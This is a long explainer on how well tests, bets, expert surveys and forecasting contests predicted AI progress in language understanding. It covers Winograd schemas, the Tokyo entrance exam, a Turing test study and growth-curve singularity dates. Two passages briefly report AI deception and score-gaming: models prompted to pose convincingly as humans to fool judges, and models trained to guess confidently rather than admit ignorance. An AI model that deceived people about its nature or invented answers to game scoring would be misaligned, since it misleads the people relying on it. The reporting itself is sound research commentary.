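A program can go unnoticed in a forum because nobody there is testing it. Some forecasters therefore set tests and said in advance what a machine would have to do to pass. The tests were pronoun puzzles, a university entrance exam, conversation with a suspicious judge, and questions about a novel. Machines have passed the pronoun puzzles, the entrance exam, and an easy version of the conversation test. Bets on harder versions are still unsettled.

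### Trophies and suitcases

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with puzzles modelled on Terry Winograd's sentence about councilmen and demonstrators. He called them Winograd schemas, and in 2012 he published a fuller case for them with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The best-known is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase.

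Levesque wanted pairs that programs couldn't solve with statistical shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun answers "suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large", so over many pairs it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Every other clue that the two sentences share fails in the same way. Only the swapped word can help, and the rules excluded pairs in which that word tends to appear near one of the nouns in other text. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" breaks the rules, since "fast" often appears near "racecar". To solve the trophy puzzle, a program apparently has to know that things must be smaller than their containers.

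*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered a 2016 competition whose first round used ambiguous pronouns from published writing. The best program got 58% right. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concede that he was right, and no longer think that solving the schemas shows general common sense. One reason is that some of the sentences were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired,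 but people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. This flaw alone cannot explain the result, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

Two other criticisms are more serious. The sentences had been on the web for years, so the programs' training text may have included them or discussions of them. Programs that chose the right noun also often failed to choose the right explanation for it. When one group of researchers tightened the scoring and tried to remove such advantages, the scores dropped significantly. So by 2019 machines could do one small part of reading that they could not do three years earlier, though the 90% score overstates how well they did it.

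### What changed between 2016 and 2019

Most of the programs in the 2016 competition relied on knowledge that people had entered by hand, and they could do little with sentences nobody had prepared them for. The programs that succeeded in 2019 were language models. A programmer can use a language model to solve the trophy puzzle by replacing "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and choosing the version to which the model assigns the higher probability.

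Those probabilities come from training on prediction. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In base 2, the penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for a probability of 1/8.

A model can greatly lower its penalty by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, a growing share of its remaining errors occur where the next word depends on what the text means, so it can lower the penalty further by learning everyday facts, for example that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

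Size mattered because small models can store few such facts. GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of OpenAI's first GPT, released two years earlier. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the average penalty fell smoothly as models, training text and computing power grew. Scores on particular tests improved much less smoothly. On Winograd schemas, programs went from chance-level scores to nearly matching people within about a year and a half, and the speed of that change is partly why so few people predicted it.

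A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it is given, so it may not answer a question. Developers therefore added training in which people rated the model's answers. From 2024 they also had models practise on problems with checkable solutions, writing out their reasoning before answering.

### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project in 2011. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was software. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), the program was to get a high score on the national university admissions test by 2016 and pass Tokyo's own, harder exam in 2021.

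The researchers built separate software for each subject. In mathematics, one component turned the question into a formula and another solved it. In physics, the program simulated the situation in the question, such as a weight on a spring, and picked the answer closest to the simulated result. The solvers were good, but it was hard to turn Japanese prose into something they could use. Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, gave the example of a factory that builds three cars a day and has to build twelve. A program with no information about how factories relate to cars could not set up the division, while an integral written as a formula was easy. Miyao thought a primary school exam would be harder than the University of Tokyo's because it relies more on common sense.

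In November 2016 the team gave up on passing. Its program had scored about the same on a version of the national test as it had a year before. Noriko Arai, who led the project, told reporters that AI was not good at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016). That was true in 2016, but it became less true over the next three years. Some of the researchers kept working on the English paper, and for the 2019 national test they switched to a pretrained language model called XLNet. It scored 154 out of 200 when applied simply and 185 after they added methods for particular types of question, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. Leaflets, advertisements and conversations were still too hard for it.

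ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's entrance exams in 2024. In 2026 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave that spring's papers to a newer version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and teachers from a large exam preparation school marked the written answers. The model scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The best human applicants scored 453 on the most competitive science track and 434 in humanities. The model scored a perfect 120 in mathematics, up from 38 in an earlier experiment.

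The forecast missed its original target of 2021 by no more than five years. That is a small error for this subject, especially since its makers had abandoned the forecast. They had also expected to need a different program for each kind of question, but one general model answered them all.

The high totals hide weaker results in some subjects. In the 2026 national test, ChatGPT got 97% across 15 subjects and did worst in Japanese language, at 90%, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. On Tokyo's own exam it got about 90% in English but only about 25% in world history, as Aliyeva reports in *ChatGPT beat top Japanese university applicants in entrance exams*. A perfect mathematics paper can make up for a bad history paper in an applicant's total, but it doesn't help someone who needs a history document read correctly.

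### Five minutes with a judge

Jones and Bergen posted the results of their five-minute Turing test in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026. Nearly 500 people took part. Some were University of California San Diego students, and the rest were paid volunteers found online. The figures below come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

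| Program | Instructions | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The persona prompt was a page of instructions telling the model to play a rather shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It doubled GPT-4.5's score, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o when both had minimal instructions. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and thorough, so without a persona they sound like chatbots. Bergen said the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

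The prompt could not anticipate what each judge would ask, so the model's success can't be credited to the prompt alone. The model had to work out from a description of a character how that character would answer a stranger's questions, which is a fairly demanding case of reading a text and acting on it. The prompt does show that the test measures how readily a model acts human as well as its ability with language.

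GPT-4.5 met Turing's criterion 25 years later than he had predicted, even with minimal instructions. When it was told to adopt a persona, judges identified it correctly in only 27% of games, well below Turing's limit of 70%. The models could still pass in a separate version of the test that Jones and Bergen ran with 15-minute conversations.

Turing's 30% threshold was not very high, however, since ELIZA, which has no knowledge of anything, missed it by only seven percentage points. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it convinced 10 of 30 judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and poor English. Its score was just over the threshold, but with so few judges, a program that usually fooled one in five could have reached that score by chance.

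The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas tossing a coin would have picked it only half the time, as a trader pointed out on *AGI When?*, a page of the prediction market Manifold. They did worse than chance because they were looking for the wrong signs, not because GPT-4.5 is more human than humans. Judges who learned how these models behave when playing a character might do considerably better, and a longer test with such judges would show whether they do.

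### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, agreed on such a test in 2002. Kapor predicted that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet against him. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

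The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three human candidates. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. Everyone may lie about their life story. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

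1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

If the judges gave the computer ranks of 3, 2 and 3, its median would be 3, and two of the people would need medians of 3 or lower. A machine exactly as convincing as the people would still fail this second condition by chance in many trials, possibly as many as half. But a session has at least three trials, the general rules do not specify how many the computer must win, and Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money.

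| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil–Kapor |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 minutes with both partners at once (15 in one version) | 2 hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human opponents | One | Three |
| Standard | Judges pick the program about as often as the person | Two of three judges call it human, and it outranks or equals two of the three people |

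A model can keep up a persona for five minutes just by being charming and brief. In a two-hour test, a judge has time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new and check whether it remembers, or ask the same question again in a different tone.

Kapor explained his side of the bet in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He argued that people's bodies, senses and feelings shape what they think and say. A computer has none of these, so a clever judge can expose it by asking about physical and emotional experience. Kapor thought a computer could not learn about such experience by scanning a library, because most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has ever written it down. He thought a machine might one day get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he regarded both as feats of memory.

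Kurzweil's case, as Kapor describes it, was that engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, copy its methods of processing information, and let the resulting machine learn by reading books. Machines did learn from reading, but they didn't need the brain scans. Kapor was right about *Jeopardy!*, which an IBM program won in 2011. He seems to have been too confident about tacit knowledge. People constantly mention what it is like to be tired or embarrassed in letters, novels and forum posts, and language models have absorbed enough of this to get through 15 minutes of questions. Kapor's condition was two hours with a judge "bent on exposing it", and nobody has yet shown that what the models have absorbed is enough for that.

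The bet remains open. Business Insider reported that in 2014 Kurzweil declined to claim victory because of Eugene Goostman, complaining of "premature announcements". He now speaks as though the main point were settled, saying in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done".

Forecasters disagree about his chances. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the site Metaculus put them at 85%, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). A month later, traders betting play money on Manifold gave him 52%, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Metaculus forecasters were less confident about a stricter test, a long one with informed judges and opponents who are trying to beat the machine. Their median date for a machine to pass it was May 2029,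 according to *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which implies a chance not far above one half by the end of that year.

Some doubts about Kurzweil's bet have more to do with the test than with language. One Manifold trader argued that no company will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The persona prompt weakens this argument, since it got models to lie about themselves without any retraining. Another trader knew of no planned test and thought the bet might end with one of the two men conceding.

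### Novels, legal briefs and invented facts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of the paper on Winograd schemas, prefers tests of whether a machine understands to tests of whether it can pass as human. In 2022 Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence, AI as flexible as human intelligence, would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks, of which a machine would have to do three. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists the tasks. One was to read novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation, going beyond the literal text. The others were to follow films in the same way, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Other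 people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

On 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. They drew up a list of ten tasks, dropping the earlier cooking task but keeping the one about the novel. The new tasks include writing obituaries without made-up details, writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize. For Brundage to win, AI must be able to do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%. A panel of judges will decide the bet, which is still open.

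Several of the tasks require high reliability. For the proofs, a later clarification suggests a test on 20 papers, in which the system must get all 20 right. A system that handled each paper correctly 97% of the time would pass only about 54% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each paper. The same arithmetic applies to a reader answering 20 questions about a novel, and it explains how a model can outscore every applicant to the University of Tokyo and still be an unsafe substitute for reading a contract.

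Long texts make the problem worse. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), people who had read recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both statements correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The 67 books were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Models did better when a single sentence of the novel contained the answer than when they had to combine events from across the book. They also often gave wrong explanations for right answers, as the Winograd programs had. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the score is out of date, but the method is still one of the closest to what Marcus asked for.

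Invented facts have a different cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance, and developers train models to do well on such tests. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a set of obscure questions. One almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined about half the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ordinary scoring puts the first model ahead, though most people would rather rely on the second. A model that guesses like this would get McCarthy's unanswerable question about the robbers' names wrong.

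### Is passing the same as understanding?

Some philosophers and linguists think that no score on any of these tests would show understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. The answers are so good that the people outside think a fluent speaker wrote them, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

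The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this person would contain two systems, one that understands Chinese and one that has no access to that understanding. The argument has changed little in over forty years. Language models have not changed it, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect.

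Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argues that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning, which it defines as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey. This claim can be tested, at least partly. In the paper's story, two people on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

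Models now give sensible answers to requests like this one. Their training text is far richer than two people's chat and contains plenty about both bears and sticks. Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems that learn from words alone, but many models have also trained on pictures, and developers have corrected them for failing to do what users meant. Bender and Koller could still say that a good answer about sticks shows only a good model of what people write about sticks. But they expected the octopus's answers to reveal its lack of understanding. If better answers no longer count as evidence, their claim has become as untestable as Searle's and has no bearing on whether a forecast about behaviour came true.

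### From "can" to "reliably"

If understanding is judged by ability, machines came to understand text between 2020 and 2025. The year 2019 is slightly too early, because the programs that beat the Winograd schemas did little more than choose between two nouns. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, answered most of McCarthy's questions in its own words. If a model must also be able to handle a live questioner, the date is 2025, the year of the Turing test result. The Tokyo exam is a still stricter standard and would move the date to 2026 at the latest.

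Machines do not yet understand text reliably, though they come close on exam-length passages in familiar subjects. They are less dependable with whole books, with questions the text does not answer, and when they have to be right every time. If the panel for the Marcus–Brundage bet applies the tests on novels and legal briefs as strictly as the bet's wording suggests, its decision after 2027 will be the first formal ruling on whether machines understand text reliably.

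## How well did surveys and forecasting contests predict progress with language?

Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about their expectations in 2016, four years before GPT-3. She asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Several of the questions were about reading and writing.

### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

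*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey. The researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. The survey listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and a random group of a few dozen respondents considered each one. The milestones were fairly exact. For example, one was to write an essay for a high school history class that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors.

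Some respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others estimated its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The group's median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and only about 6% of them had also answered in 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with what AI had done by then. The dates he gives for the 2016 survey are up to three years earlier than the published ones, probably because he used only the answers of people who had named a year for a 50% chance. Those people tended to give earlier dates. The table shows both versions.

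| Language task | 2016 median, as first published | 2016 median, as graded in 2023 | 2022 median, as graded in 2023 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| The same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
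| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Very probably by 2026 |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | Apparently not yet |

The first four achievement dates are Alexander's. He did not count translation as achieved in 2023. But the milestone requires only the quality of a bilingual amateur, and current models very probably meet that standard in the widely spoken languages it covers.

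### How good were the answers?

By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late, so it had no overall bias toward early or late dates. He found only one serious error. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

The 2022 panel did far worse. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander graded the survey, and the panel had predicted all nine too late. It had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the panel didn't expect a machine good enough to win that tournament until 2027.

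Respondents may have assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved, and imagined a harder version of any that wasn't. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had solved these when the panel answered, so respondents had no reason to imagine harder versions, but they still put them between four and ten years away. The panel was also bad at ranking the tasks. The correlation between how soon it expected AI to manage a task and whether AI had done so was only 0.1 to 0.2.

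Alexander marks 11 milestones as achieved in one table but nine in the other, which leaves out speech transcription and the reconstruction of a scene from video. The 2022 panel had expected both in 2027, so counting them makes its record worse.

The even result for 2016 also obscures a difference between kinds of task. Going by the median dates that Grace and colleagues published, all four language tasks achieved by 2023 came one to four years earlier than the panel expected. The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about games and physical work, such as Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry. The history essay, Alexander's most striking example, arrived exactly on time by the median he used, but the published median was off by three years.

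But his judges were generous about factual questions. That milestone requires a machine to answer *any* easily searched question better than an expert who can look things up. ChatGPT could answer many such questions in 2022, but it also invented facts. A judge who insisted on reliability would pick a later year for the two factual tasks, though not for poker. The dates forecast for those two tasks in 2016 would then look better, and even those forecast in 2022 might look reasonable.

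### A distance that sounds reasonable

The researchers almost certainly knew at least as much about AI in 2022 as in 2016. Alexander suggests that many of them had no detailed model of when AI would be able to do a task, so they chose a waiting time that sounded right. Six years, for instance, suggests that a problem is hard but that good people are working on it. Someone who always answers "six years" says 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer looks far better than the second, although the same habit produced both. Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away, describes the same habit over a longer period.

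Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for the typical milestone moved three years later. As a rough comparison, it would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to their original waiting times.

Among the language tasks, the predicted date moved the full six years later for answering questions with no agreed answer, four years later for translation and two for the history essay. The date for a best-selling novel came 14 years closer, which a fixed waiting time cannot explain. GPT-3 had appeared in the meantime, and the researchers had presumably noticed how well it wrote. A shift of three years could also mean that researchers had changed their minds about tasks where progress had been slow. A fixed waiting time therefore probably explains part of the error, but the data are not enough to tell how much.

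ChatGPT changed researchers' minds, but only moderately. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey again, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the dates for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by one year on average, although 11 of them moved later. About 14 months had passed since the previous survey, so the average wait had shrunk by a little over two years.

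The hardest task on the 2023 list was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives a median wait of 27 years, until 2050.

The experts behind that median disagreed widely about how soon AI would manage this. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

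### Two wordings, 77 years apart

The surveys also asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour").

| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation |
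|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. Yet in 2016 the researchers' date for every job was 77 years later than their date for every task, and in 2023 the gap was still 69 years. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but groups drawn at random from the same researchers should have given similar dates.

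Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers *would* replace everyone, although both questions were only about when machines *could* do the work.

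A smaller change in wording also mattered. In 2023, people asked to name the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away. People asked for the probability by fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both questions.

Other surveys have had worse problems. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people in one study put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events for comparison, their median estimate was 750,000 times lower.

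Forecasts also varied with who answered. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations did not predict respondents' forecasts. Enthusiasts may be more likely to answer such surveys, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this bias is small, because the invitations did not reveal the subject in detail and 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part.

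One remedy is to stop quoting the earlier date alone. News reports that give only "2047" omit the date of 2116 that the same survey produced with the other wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* favours combining the answers to both wordings and showing how widely individual answers differ.

Later figures do not settle the matter. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the newest large panel, covering April and May 2026. The survey asked panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance of this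 happening before 2100 at 80% and, if it did happen, gave a median date of 2050.

The experts' dates assume that it happens this century, and they gave a 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Their other answers put that in the late 2050s, about a decade later than the 2047 from the 2023 survey, even though the newer definition doesn't require robots to match people at physical work and AI had improved enormously between the surveys. The two surveys asked different people about different events, so the later date does not mean that researchers had all become more pessimistic.

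### Contests on test scores

Entrants in forecasting contests usually predict something narrower, such as the best score any AI system will have achieved on a particular test by a particular date. Four contests cover most of the period when language models improved fastest.

| Contest | Forecasters | How far ahead | Errors on AI test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 25 to 100 site users per question | Six months to over six years | Too low |
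| Forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores, 2021 | Forecasters on the site Hypermind | About ten months | Too low |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 people with excellent forecasting records and 74 experts | Up to three years for the scores graded so far | Too low |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 volunteers, many of them new to AI work | One year | Two nearly exact, two too low, one too high |

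Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analysed 69 questions whose answers had since become known. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, much as the errors about language and robots did in the 2016 survey. Despite prize money, the forecasts were only slightly better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where zero means spreading the probability evenly over the possible range, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus.

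The 2021 forecasts show how a new method can overturn a short-range forecast. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned them and reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). For June 2022, the forecasters expected top scores of about 57% on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and about 13% on MATH, which consists of competition problems written in words. The actual scores were about 68% on MMLU and 50% on MATH. The MATH score came from Minerva, a model that Google had trained on large amounts of mathematical writing and that worked through each problem step by step.

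The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included "superforecasters", who had beaten most competitors in earlier contests on subjects such as politics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the early results in 2025. Four questions concerned AI performance: MMLU, MATH, a test of reading long passages, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to what happened, and the experts about 25%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' general skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI.

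The forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed them with the organisers. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast for a test of machine learning research was almost as accurate. Forecasters were seven percentage points too high on a test of fixing software. They were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills, partly because some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

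The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened. While it was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Without the later answers, the survey's FrontierMath forecast would have been far too low as well.

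Results outside the tests were harder to predict. The same forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

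Forecasters were still underestimating the pace of progress in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how long a software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time in tests by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

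### Why a test score is easier to forecast than human-level AI

Someone predicting next year's score on a test knows this year's score and usually several earlier ones. The test stays the same, and the score cannot go above 100%. The result is known within a year, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes before they try again.

Trends are much less useful for predicting the distant future than the near future. Suppose forecasters agree that some measure of AI ability at least doubles each year and at most quadruples. Their predictions for next year can differ by a factor of two, but their predictions for ten years ahead can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. This may not matter much over short periods, since Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts less than a year ahead. But the researchers surveyed had to look several decades ahead.

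High-level machine intelligence also has no score that measures progress towards it. It arrives only when a machine can do the last remaining task, so the date depends on which task proves hardest, and people are bad at guessing that. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work.

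Predicting test scores accurately is weak evidence that a forecaster is also right about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on every score for the coming year and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because one thinks the tests measure most of what it requires and the other thinks they leave out the hardest part.

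## Can a growth curve give the singularity a date?

The surveys relied on researchers' judgement about AI. Other forecasters have tried to do without it by fitting an equation to the growth of the world's population or economy and calculating when the result becomes infinite. Mathematicians called such a point a singularity long before anyone applied the word to machines. The best-known of these calculations gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

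### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate stays the same, so it doubles at regular intervals. It grows hyperbolically if the percentage rate rises with its size. In the simplest case, the percentage rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Both quantities in the table start at 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

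| Size | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

The exponential quantity eventually passes any size, but it is finite in every year. The hyperbolic one doubles after 100 years, then after another 50, then another 25, and so on. These waiting times add up to 200 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 200.

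The equation for exponential growth is dN/dt = aN, where N is the size, dN/dt is the amount added per year and a is a constant. For hyperbolic growth it is dN/dt = aN². Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²) dN/dt = a, and the left side is the rate at which 1/N falls. So 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. If the starting size is N₀, 1/N starts at 1/N₀ and reaches zero after 1/(aN₀) years, when N becomes infinite. Since aN₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. At 0.5% a year, as in the table, that is 200 years, and at 2% it is 50.

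A hyperbolic growth curve gives a date, the time at which 1/N reaches zero. Under exponential growth, 1/N keeps halving but never reaches zero, so forecasters who extend exponential trends in computer hardware, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, have to decide how much computing power is enough.

### A birthday on Friday the 13th

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied this mathematics to the human population. All three worked in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. They first considered fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, whose populations grow more slowly as they crowd together and compete. People, however, can communicate, so they can form coalitions and in effect work as one team against nature. A larger team might do better, in which case the growth rate would rise with the population.

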